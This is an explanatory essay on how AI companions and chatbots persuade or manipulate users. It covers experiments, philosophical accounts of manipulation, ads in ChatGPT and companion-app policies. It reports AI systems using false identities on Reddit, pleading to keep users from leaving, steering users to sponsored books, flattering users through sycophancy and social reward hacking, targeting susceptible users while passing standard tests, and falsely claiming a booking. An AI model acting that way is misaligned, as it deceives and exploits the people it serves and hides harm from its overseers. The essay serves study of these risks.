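The effect was small even though the models can be persuasive. In an earlier test with 1,000 people, open conversations about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. But the researchers deliberately held the models back, and a company willing to deceive its users might not. Linch describes a case in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some of the accounts used false identities, including that of a rape victim. The accounts seem to have been more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's human users, whereas in OpenAI's own tests, people rating written arguments had put the same model at about the 78th percentile. This suggests that ethical experiments can underestimate what an unscrupulous operator could do. However,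 the forum's users had come for an argument, so the AI did not have to wait for a chance to persuade them.

No one had trained the assistant to persuade, either. Velez and colleagues changed only its instructions, and they acknowledge that post-training could make a model more effective. Judging by the gains in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, such training would probably make a model only moderately more persuasive in a single conversation. It would not make users bring up politics more often, unless the company also rewarded the model for steering conversations towards the subject.

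A companion could create openings in other ways. Lita, the research companion, messaged its users first, and a companion that does so need not wait for someone to mention taxes. In the field experiment, the share of people who encountered basic income nearly doubled after the researchers added the news story and suggested topics, which were much milder prompts. Hidden persuasion can also work once the subject comes up, as it did in the same team's test on social media, though that effect was no longer detectable about nine weeks after the secret instruction ended.

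Users might also be more receptive to a companion than to a general assistant. In the field experiment, the hidden arguments moved people who had trusted the assistant beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations and the rest by 0.021, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even the trusting group had known the assistant for only a few weeks, and all participants were aware that the study might expose them to persuasion. But people who discover that a companion they saw as a friend was promoting an advertiser's interests may be angrier than people who find a bias in a search tool.

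Heavy use would increase the number of mentions. Someone who talks to a companion three times a day has nearly 1,100 conversations a year, and if a subject came up in 3.4% of them, they would hear about it 37 times. The voters who saw 754 adverts barely changed, so 37 brief mentions might have very little effect. But those voters had no particular reason to trust the adverts, and illusory truth, the tendency to believe claims after hearing them repeatedly, disappears when people distrust the source. Repetition might have more effect when it comes from a trusted companion, though the field experiment was too short to tell.

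The limits on political persuasion apply least to the subjects people discuss with companions. Basic income is a remote question for most people, and the assistant needed a pretext to mention it. Someone who asks a companion what to cook gives it an opportunity to recommend a brand. The weak effects of commercial advertising are some reassurance, although people usually see adverts while doing something else, whereas this recommendation would answer a question they had just asked.

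Decisions about a user's own life differ even more from the experiment. A woman who is thinking of leaving her husband may raise the subject herself every night for months, and she wants to know what the companion thinks, so it does not need to compete for her attention or disguise a change of topic. She may still reject its advice, and her friends may talk her out of following it, but she would not be protected, as most people were from the arguments about basic income, by how rarely the subject comes up.

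## When influence becomes manipulation

Suppose a company ran Velez and colleagues' experiment with hidden arguments on its own customers without telling them. The results suggest that few opinions would change. Many people would still say the company had wronged its customers, including those who never changed their minds, because they thought the assistant was there to help them while the company was also using it to influence them.

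This objection doesn't depend on whether the persuasion works, so persuasion experiments can't refute it. But anyone who makes it has to explain what the wrong is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### The false friend

*Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025) introduced the term "fake friend dilemma" for cases where users think a chatbot is acting in their best interest when it serves other goals. To illustrate it, Erickson prompted ChatGPT to write the kind of answers that advertisers might one day pay for. In the example, an invented user with symptoms of depression asks how to feel better. One answer promotes a "refreshing Pepsi", another an antidepressant, and the most extreme one vodka. Since Erickson asked for these answers, they are not evidence that ChatGPT gives them to real users. The antidepressant might help, but Erickson worries that an advert for it would look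 like medical advice. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) extends the idea to political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance.

A friend who recommends a builder and secretly takes a commission has done something wrong, even if the builder is excellent. A shop assistant on commission can be just as friendly without betraying anyone, because customers know what the friendliness is for. In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier expects that people will think of AI systems as friends when they are really services, and that the companies controlling them will exploit the mistake.

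*The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling et al., 2024) lists exploiting the user's emotional dependence among the things that would make a relationship between a user and an AI assistant inappropriate. The paper points out that these relationships always involve a third party, the developer, which can change or withdraw the product with little harm to itself. Users also can't keep an AI honest in the ways they would a friend. A human friend caught lying has to face anger, disappointment and a loss of trust, but the paper notes that none of these can hurt an AI.

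Erickson's definition of the dilemma could cover almost any commercial companion, since every company wants its users' money. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) goes further and denies that generative AI can be a true friend at all, which would make even a harmless companion a false friend. The argument is stronger if it covers only companions whose other goals change what they tell the user. A companion's maker may wrong users if its hope that they will renew their subscriptions shapes the companion's advice, but the hope alone does not wrong them. Friends try to influence each other all the time, so the argument still needs an account of which kinds of influence are wrong.

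### Four conversations

The main accounts of manipulation are easier to compare on the same examples. Ruth, the invented hospital worker who drives to her early shifts, has four conversations with her companion:

- The companion tells her that its operator supports the charge for driving into the city centre, and gives her accurate reasons to support it too.
- Ruth asks what to cook, and the companion suggests a brand of curry paste without mentioning that the manufacturer paid for the suggestion.
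- Ruth says she is cancelling her subscription, and the companion begs her to stay because it will be lonely without her.
- Ruth has had chest pains for weeks. Her father died of a heart attack after ignoring his. The companion brings up his death, and she books an appointment with a doctor.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Their example is a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late in the summer. If she argues that they will earn more commission, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading them, because they can weigh what she says and refuse. If she threatens to sack them, she is coercing them. Even then, they know exactly why they are staying late, whereas people who are manipulated don't fully understand why they acted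 as they did.

Susser and colleagues judge manipulation by whether the person is aware of the influence, not by whether the decision is a good one. Suppose you plan to spend the evening drinking, though you agree you shouldn't. Your friends know you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You read the articles and stay sober. You have made a better decision, but your friends have still manipulated you because they influenced it covertly.

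On this account, the open argument for the driving charge is persuasion, and the curry paste is manipulation if Ruth's trust in her companion counts as a vulnerability. Whether the conversation about her father is manipulation depends on how the companion brings him up. If it mentions him as though it were just reminiscing, it is doing what the friends did with the articles, but if it says plainly that it is bringing him up because she should see a doctor, it is not manipulating her. The plea is not manipulation either, because Ruth can see that the companion is trying to keep her.

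Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks this kind of verdict is wrong. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. He openly tries to make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. In another example, a marketing expert starts repeatedly seeing adverts for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows how they work and why she is seeing them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

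Klenk also makes a deeper objection, that if manipulation has to stay hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim notices it. If a car salesman makes the same appeal to two buyers' vanity and only one sees through it, the account implies that he manipulated only the other. That would be strange, because he treated them identically. The account also seems to make victims partly responsible for preventing manipulation, and Klenk worries that governments would respond by educating the public instead of restraining the companies. Defenders could say that an attempt to hide the influence is enough to make it manipulation, which would resolve the salesman example but not the example of the father, who hides nothing.

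### Influence that leads people astray

On Robert Noggle's account, as Susser and colleagues describe it, people's beliefs should ideally be true, their desires should be for things they have reason to want, and their emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating people means moving their beliefs, desires or emotions away from these ideals. If the companion has no experiences, it will not be lonely, so Ruth has nothing to feel guilty about. Its plea might therefore manipulate her by making her feel guilty, even though it does so openly.

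By contrast, the companion is not manipulating her in the conversation about her father, even if she never notices what it is doing, because weeks of chest pain are a good reason to be afraid and her father's history makes the fear more appropriate. It would be manipulating her if it told her that her father would be ashamed of her. The curry paste is a harder case because it may be exactly what she wants for dinner. Her only false belief would then be that the companion chose it on its merits. That is enough for manipulation if false beliefs about an adviser count as well as false beliefs about the product.

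The open argument may be unacceptable even if its facts are accurate, because, as *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, someone can change another person's decision by disclosing true facts selectively. The companion might give Ruth the evidence on clean air and leave out that she would have to pay the charge every working day. She would be misled even though each of her new beliefs was true. Whether the argument is acceptable therefore depends on what a fair picture would include, and people who disagree about the charge may disagree about that too.

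Susser and colleagues object that leading someone astray is not always manipulation. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink. Your friends don't want to feel like drunks, so they keep putting the finest martinis in front of you until you give in. They have made you want something you have reason to avoid, but you knew what they were doing and the choice was yours. Susser and colleagues think this is plainly not manipulation.

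Another case that Klenk discusses makes this less clear. In it, someone openly tempts a recovering alcoholic, who is their rival for a promotion, to start drinking again. The two cases have nearly the same structure, and it is hard to deny that the second is manipulation. If it is, the friends' openness does not excuse them. Perhaps they seem less guilty only because less is at stake.

Noggle and Barnhill also disagree about what determines the ideals. For Noggle, they are whatever the manipulator believes them to be. The father in the New York example would therefore not be manipulating his daughter, because he thinks she ought to feel guilty, and neither would an operator who sincerely thought users should feel guilty about leaving. Barnhill avoids this result by using what is actually in the target's interest, but then someone has to judge what is good for Ruth.

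### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's account of manipulation has two conditions: the manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something by a particular method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Klenk originally called this "careless" influence but prefers "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because manipulators often plan with great care.

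One way to apply the account is to ask whether the operator would have used the same method if it had revealed no reasons. An operator that recommends the curry paste because of the payment, or uses the plea because it keeps subscribers, probably would. In the chest pains example, the answer depends on why the companion mentions Ruth's father. His death is a real reason for her to see a doctor, and if the companion brings it up for that reason, it is not manipulating her. If the company instead chose this appeal because it had tested 20 and found that mentioning dead relatives produced the most appointments, the same sentence would be manipulation, and nobody could tell the difference from a transcript.

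Even the open argument could be manipulative. Some of Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots sent whichever draft reply was predicted to change the person's opinion most. That reply might be full of accurate facts, but the software would have sent one with no reasons in it if that had scored higher. If Ruth's companion worked this way, its argument would be manipulative on Klenk's account, even though she knew whose policy it was promoting. Although this verdict sounds harsh, it identifies a real problem, because the companion would have given Ruth good reasons only if they happened to score highest.

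The three accounts agree only about the curry paste, and even there one verdict comes with a condition:

| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Leading astray | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open argument for the charge | No | Only if the overall picture misleads | Only if the operator would use whatever worked |
| Undisclosed sponsored product | Yes | Yes, if false beliefs about the adviser count | Yes |
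| Plea not to leave | No, if its purpose is plain | Yes, because guilt is out of place | Yes, if the operator uses it because it works |
| Father's death, to get Ruth to a doctor | Only if the companion conceals its aim | No, because fear is appropriate | Only if the operator would use whatever worked |

Telling Ruth about the manufacturer's payment would be enough to avoid manipulation on the first two accounts, but not on Klenk's if the operator was still willing to recommend anything for a fee.

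The obvious objection to Klenk's account is that it covers too much. Parents often get small children to do things without explaining why, and Klenk counts this as manipulation. He also counts officials steering people's choices without trying to give them any insight, and even some coercion. He avoids absurd conclusions by treating "manipulation" as a neutral description, so it takes a further argument to show when manipulation is wrong. For companions, the false-friend argument can provide that argument. Ruth relies on her companion for honest advice, and it has encouraged her to, so its operator owes her more concern for her reasons than a billboard's owner does.

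### A bad process with a good outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) distinguish between harm caused by the outcome of persuasion and harm caused by the process. If Ruth buys an overpriced curry paste, the outcome harms her. If the paste is good and cheap, any harm lies in how the companion got her to buy it. An honest argument can also lead to a harmful outcome, such as Ruth supporting a charge that she can't afford. The experiments on persuasion mostly measured outcomes, such as opinions, signatures and donations, so small effects in them aren't evidence that the process was acceptable.

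In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation mainly harms autonomy, a person's ability to make decisions they recognise as their own. They consider this a deeper harm than losing money. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply that researchers need to test empirically whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy rather than assume that it does.

The sceptics' evidence counts against sweeping claims that users no longer think for themselves. The tiny average shift in Velez and colleagues' experiment is hard to describe as a serious loss of self-government. But the evidence doesn't rule out that a company has wronged its users. Someone who secretly reads your diary has wronged you, even if nothing comes of it. The evidence still matters to how serious the wrong is, since most people would think it worse if that person had also used the diary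 to break up your marriage.

Klenk's account of manipulation fits this complaint better than the other two. Its conditions concern what the manipulator is trying to do, so they apply even when the attempt fails. Under the other two accounts, a companion that never affects Ruth's decisions, beliefs or feelings has at most tried to manipulate her.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

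People usually think of manipulation as something done on purpose, and it is unclear whether a language model has purposes. That question hardly matters when an operator writes a sponsor's name into the system prompt, because the operator is then the manipulator and is using the companion as a tool.

The plea is harder to judge if nobody wrote it. A company might reward its model for long conversations, and the model might learn that sounding hurt keeps people talking. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) calls this "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI earns its reward in a way its designers did not want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, the AI uses social cues to shape what users want and believe, which improves its score on something like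 conversation length or user ratings at the expense of users' long-term well-being. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. People can at least recognise deliberate manipulation, such as a con artist's, and take precautions.

*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, focuses on whether influence is accidental. Some orchids look so much like female bees that males try to mate with them and carry off the pollen. The resemblance is not accidental, even though nobody intended it, because it spread through its effect on bees. Training can similarly favour an AI companion's pleading replies because of their effect on users.

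Noggle's account of manipulation is harder than Barnhill's to apply to an AI companion or toy, because it requires the manipulator to have beliefs about what people should believe, want and feel, which a language model may not have. Barnhill's account depends on whether the effect serves the user's interests, so it might apply whatever the model believes.

On Klenk's account, the company itself can be the manipulator, because it wants users to stay, uses whatever method training produces, and doesn't care whether that method shows them any reason to stay. This holds even if nobody at the company imagined the pleading. The company has even less of an excuse once its staff have read the transcripts and left the system running. In most commercial cases, then, the operator's aims are enough to establish manipulation, without settling whether the model has aims of its own.

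Some influence is unintended. The model in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment moved people towards feminism even when no one had assigned it a position. An unplanned leaning like that could be unfair to people who disagree, especially if it reached millions of users, but calling it manipulation would go beyond the word's usual meaning. Manzini and colleagues use the word more broadly than Klenk's definition allows. They think users can become emotionally dependent, and so exposed to manipulation, without the assistant or its developers intending it.

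### Whether knowing it is a machine amounts to consent

Companion users generally know that they are talking to software, so one could argue that they have accepted whatever it does to their feelings. In *All too human?*, the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin helps to test this argument by distinguishing between people who attribute a mind to something "ironically", as when they discuss the motives of a character in a novel, and people who do so sincerely. Users who treat a companion as interactive fiction are in less danger. Their position is similar to that of readers who cry over a novel and have no complaint against the novelist.

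Shevlin suspects that many users are sincere. When Replika suspended erotic role-play in early 2023, one user said the company had taken away their best friend, and another said the relationship had been as real as the one with his wife. These reactions suggest sincerity but don't prove it, since people also grieve for characters in cancelled television series. Shevlin also cites a survey in which two-thirds of respondents agreed, at least partly, that ChatGPT is conscious. He allows that attitudes lie on a continuum from make-believe to full conviction.

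People can respond to a machine as a confidant even when they know it is a machine. Kirk and colleagues retell a story about Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

Manzini and colleagues take three conditions for valid consent from medical ethics. The person must be capable of consenting (a particular difficulty with children), must consent voluntarily, and must know the relevant facts. Ruth would need to know that the companion is a machine, but also that a manufacturer had paid for it to mention the curry paste, or that the company had trained it to keep her talking. People who watch a film agree to be moved to tears, but that agreement doesn't cover hidden advertising.

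People must also be able to withdraw their consent, and a plea that makes Ruth feel guilty about cancelling makes that harder. Manzini and colleagues think emotional dependence could even allow a companion to coerce users, if leaving no longer felt like an acceptable option. They also doubt that accepting the terms and conditions on the first day is enough, because users often don't read them and can't foresee everything they will later use an assistant for.

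Asking users again after a year would help, but Kirk and colleagues point out that people's preferences change during a relationship with an AI, partly because of the relationship. If Ruth says she is happy with how her companion influences her, her happiness may itself be a result of that influence. Long marriages also change people's preferences, and we still accept that spouses can consent. But an AI companion, unlike a spouse, may have been trained on millions of conversations to make its users content.

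Consent works best when the user asks for the influence. Manzini and colleagues want assistants to benefit users when users ask for it and in the way they expect. Ruth might tell her companion that she always puts off seeing doctors and ask it to nag her by any honest means, including reminding her of her father. On Klenk's account, the reminder could still be manipulation, but she would have little reason to complain. Her permission would not cover using her father's death to sell her life insurance.

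## What companies and training reward

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which tend to bring in more when people stay longer. This gives companies a clear incentive to keep users talking, and a less certain incentive to influence what users buy or believe.

### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye to the chatbot before leaving in 12% to 23% of conversations on three platforms, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A farewell is useful to a company because it shows the user is about to leave while the chatbot can still reply.

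To test how companion apps respond to goodbyes, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then signed off. They collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps, and two of the researchers judged which replies were manipulative. Across five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.ai at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, so companion apps evidently don't have to behave this way.

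About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer to a question, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye and continued the conversation. Some of these replies are mild. Friends say things like "You're leaving already?", and that would not count as manipulation under every definition.

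The tactics keep people talking, though not for long. In an experiment, 1,161 people each chatted with a stand-in companion for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. Those who got a polite goodbye stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The increase is large in proportion but amounts to only 82 seconds. Part of it comes from the tactic's design, because the chatbot did not reveal the "one more thing" until the person replied. The other four tactics tested kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

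Curiosity explained the extra time people spent after the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages they sent after the app's pushier ones. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept typing, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many were polite to the software as it tried to keep them talking.

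Guilt played no detectable part, which is unsurprising after only 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot. It may matter more in a long relationship. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" their companion by deleting or neglecting their account. But curiosity doesn't require a relationship. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

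De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the tactics might drive users away. They showed 1,137 people a short exchange with an imaginary app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale from 0 to 100. A plain sign-off scored 46. A companion that grabbed the user's arm scored 74, and one that said it existed solely for the user scored 70. The "one more thing" message, the tactic that held people longest, scored 43, which is indistinguishable from the plain sign-off. But people were judging one message in an app they did not use, and they would probably tire of the same hook every night for a month.

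The study cannot show that anyone at these companies planned the replies, which could come from the operator's instructions or from training. On Character.ai, users write many of the characters, so a boyfriend character may be possessive because a user wanted him to be.

### Steering a purchase

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence on selling through a chatbot. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. Software randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

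| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

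Random choice would have produced 20%. Moving from a search page to a chatbot had little effect by itself. Nearly all of the effect came from the instruction to persuade, and it appeared with all five models. The last column shows the average share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. Only 22% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias.

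The models rarely invented anything. They praised the sponsored books, but customers were most likely to choose one when the model also made the alternatives sound worse, by adding caveats or describing them in a flat sentence or two. Customers would find this hard to notice, because a lukewarm description of a book looks honest. They also chose sponsored books more often when the model linked the book to their stated tastes. Salvi and colleagues did not assign these techniques at random, so the techniques may not have caused the choices. Still, personal details could well help more with picking a novel, which is a matter of taste, than they did in arguments about policy.

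The result for the labels is the most worrying, but it is also uncertain. Labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance, and the people who saw them took part in a separate study about two weeks after those who did not. The published standard errors give a plausible range from a 12-point reduction to a one-point increase, so labels may help a fair amount. But even with a 12-point reduction, nearly half of the people who saw labels would still have picked a sponsored book.

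Participants who had been steered seemed to value their choice about as much as anyone else. When offered a dollar in exchange for their book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five points in the three persuasion groups and by about one in the search group. This suggests that some people minded the steering, though most of those who had kept their book still did.

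People are easily persuaded to choose a free novel. Someone choosing a mortgage would probably compare more offers and listen less to the chatbot. But the effect could also be larger in practice, because the sponsored books were random, whereas a real advertiser would pay to reach the readers most likely to want its book, and the participants had no earlier relationship with the chatbot. The result also helps explain why hidden arguments had so little effect in Velez and colleagues' field experiment. Hiding the persuasion roughly halved its effect here, but a substantial effect remained, probably because these participants had asked for a recommendation and the chatbot did not have to wait for a chance to make one.

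### Advertising in chatbots now

ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, already shows ads. OpenAI announced a trial in the United States on 9 February (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). It later reported that advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). In October it reported that ads were available in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

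These ads work very differently from the persuasive chatbot in the book experiment. *Ads in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, states that a separate system selects the ads and that they appear, labeled, below the answer on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. It also states that advertisers cannot change ChatGPT's answers or read anyone's chats. If this is accurate, the ads most resemble the chatbot in the experiment that put sponsored books first and described them neutrally, which barely changed what people chose.

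ChatGPT selects ads based on the current chat and, if the user has personalisation switched on, can also draw on past chats and stored memories. Osmundson's (2026) *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* describes a custom language model that infers what a user wants over several turns. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* reports that advertisers may tell OpenAI what people bought, though the policy does not specify which categories of purchase data they send. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* reports that OpenAI may pass "limited identifiers" to marketers, but that a spokesperson denied sharing conversations.

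OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, rules out some of the uses of advertising that critics of companions fear most. It bans political ads, and it bars ads from conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, or a real person's loneliness, grief or relationship distress. An inhaler ad also should not appear when a mother talks about her son's asthma. OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s.

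The rule covers where an ad may appear, but it does not by itself stop a system from using what it learned in one conversation to choose an ad in another. To keep ads away from lonely or dependent users, as the rule requires, the software must also be able to recognise them, and a less scrupulous company could use the same ability to find them.

Dedicated companion apps make fewer promises. AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), an audit from Trinity College Dublin, examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. All five acknowledge tracking users and using data for advertising, and all mention using data to train AI. Linky and Nomi reserve the right to use personal data for "any purpose". HiWaifu's policy leaves it unclear whether other companies can receive conversations. Replika treats AI training as a necessary part of its contract with the user, which implies that the user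 has no say in it. Some of the policies rule out sharing conversations with third parties. The policies don't prove that any company has used what someone confided to sell them something, but they would do little to prevent it.

The auditors also counted 276 "dark patterns", design choices that steer users towards what benefits the company. Replika, for example, has a diary that prompts users to discuss particular topics and reveal more about themselves. Three of the apps score the relationship and unlock features, such as more intimacy, as the score rises. The count depends on the auditors' judgement, and AI Accountability Lab concedes that it is hard to confirm how much any of these features changes what people do.

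### How training for approval produces flattery

Developers can build a flattering chatbot without intending to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a stage of post-training in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the developer's software scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

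Suppose Ruth tells her AI companion after a terrible shift that she is going to resign tomorrow. One reply applauds her courage, while another asks whether she has enough savings and suggests sleeping on it. If she gives the first a thumbs-up and ignores the second, the next training update makes the model slightly more likely to applaud. Across millions of users, the model learns to applaud, even though no engineer chose that and Ruth may regret resigning.

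Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. What matters is whether agreeing with the user goes together with a higher score among the replies the model already gives. In the simplest case, where a reply either agrees or doesn't, the early change in how often the model agrees is roughly

s × p(1 − p) × (average score when it agrees − average score when it doesn't),

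where p is the share of replies that agree and s is the amount of training. If the model agrees half the time and agreement scores 0.2 higher, a small amount of training (s = 0.1) adds 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. That is tiny, but training repeats the step many times. The sign depends only on the gap between the two averages. A modest bias in what people reward is therefore enough to push a model towards flattery, and scoring corrections higher would push it the other way.

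People do seem to have that bias. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants talked live with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated its replies 0.4 points higher in quality, trusted it more and were half a point more likely to say they would return. They also became about a point more certain that they were in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship at issue. A company that looked only at ratings and return visits would conclude that the sycophantic version was the better product.

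OpenAI made roughly this mistake in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes to memory and other things. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI thinks the thumbs-up signal probably amplified the shift, but it cannot isolate the cause because it changed several things at once. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the update's failure, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

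Newer research suggests that user approval only partly explains sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. Before training on people's preferences between replies, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test of social flattery, the big increase came earlier, when the models learned from example answers and their scores rose from 41–53% to 75–84%.

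In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) also found that people's preference for agreeable replies is weak, and often strongest where agreeing is right. But the preference varied with who was judging. When a user made an unsound claim about morality or a dispute with someone, the more agreeable reply had a 23-point advantage among visitors to a public chatbot-rating site, but a two-point disadvantage among annotators recruited across five countries for research on diverse values.

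These findings don't show that training on thumbs-up ratings is harmless. The models that Yang and colleagues tested were small, and none of the three learned from the reactions of a companion app's customers. Most likely, models pick up flattery from ordinary training text and examples, and rewarding approval can then make it worse. If so, a company can't prevent flattery just by avoiding thumbs-up data.

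Good intentions can have the same effect. "Supportive" is the first word many people would use to describe a good companion, but when Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model, without mentioning flattery, to write grading criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded replies that "validate their views". The team then trained a small model on criteria for 20 such values and, for comparison, on criteria for their opposites. The model agreed when it shouldn't have in 39.9% of cases after training on the first set and 36.9% after training on the second. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce one.

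### Learning who is susceptible

A model that behaves well with most people and badly with a few is much harder to catch than one that flatters everyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training could produce the first kind. The researchers trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to simulated users tempted by drugs, theft or violence.

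Most of these simulated users rewarded sensible advice. A minority, whose descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to do what they were tempted to do. Treating everyone the same way lost points with one group or the other, so a model scored highest by using the descriptions to tell the groups apart. Training produced a model that did this even when only 2% of users were susceptible. It encouraged those users and gave the rest appropriate advice.

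Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed the bad behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original because the tests contained few of the cues that set off the behaviour. Adding safety examples barely helped, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better but could backfire. In a flight-booking task where the booking tool was broken, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming to have booked the ticket, so the model learned to talk people out of the trip instead.

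Williams and colleagues simulated all their users and wrote some of them to be susceptible. The experiment can't show how many such people exist or whether a company has ever trained a model this way by accident. It does show that a model trained this way learns to identify susceptible users if there are any. The models were small ones from 2024, but a more capable model should be better at spotting the cues.

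A companion's memory would supply plenty of cues. In the Meta study, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase was 21 points for GPT-4o Mini and only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the question. Notes about the user were enough to produce the effect, without any training on that user. The profiles were synthetic and the questions were designed to invite flattery, so the figures won't carry over directly to real companions.

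### When an owner has a view

Companies have less financial incentive to influence users' politics, but an owner with strong opinions may not need one. The best-known case is from May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, made claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, and it began publishing Grok's prompts afterwards. Musk had made similar claims himself, but xAI did not name whoever made the change, and no public evidence shows that he ordered it.

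The episode is good evidence that such influence takes little effort, since one person's edit changed what a chatbot told the public, with no retraining. It is weak evidence that owners are likely to go undetected, because the claims turned up in unrelated conversations, where they stood out. If the instruction had applied only when someone asked about South Africa, the answers would have looked ordinary.

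### What holds companies back

A company that relies on subscriptions has a financial reason not to sell its users' trust. Suppose Ruth pays $10 a month for a companion, and a curry-paste maker offers the company 50 cents to have the companion recommend its product to her. If the recommendation raises the chance that she cancels this month by more than five percentage points, the company loses money on average, even before counting her later payments. If she might otherwise stay for two years, an increase of less than half a percentage point would make the deal unprofitable.

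A company has little goodwill to lose with a user who was about to leave anyway, so it may as well try to keep them for another week. De Freitas and colleagues describe companion apps as having high long-run churn, meaning that many customers don't stay. An obscure app also has less of a reputation to protect than OpenAI does.

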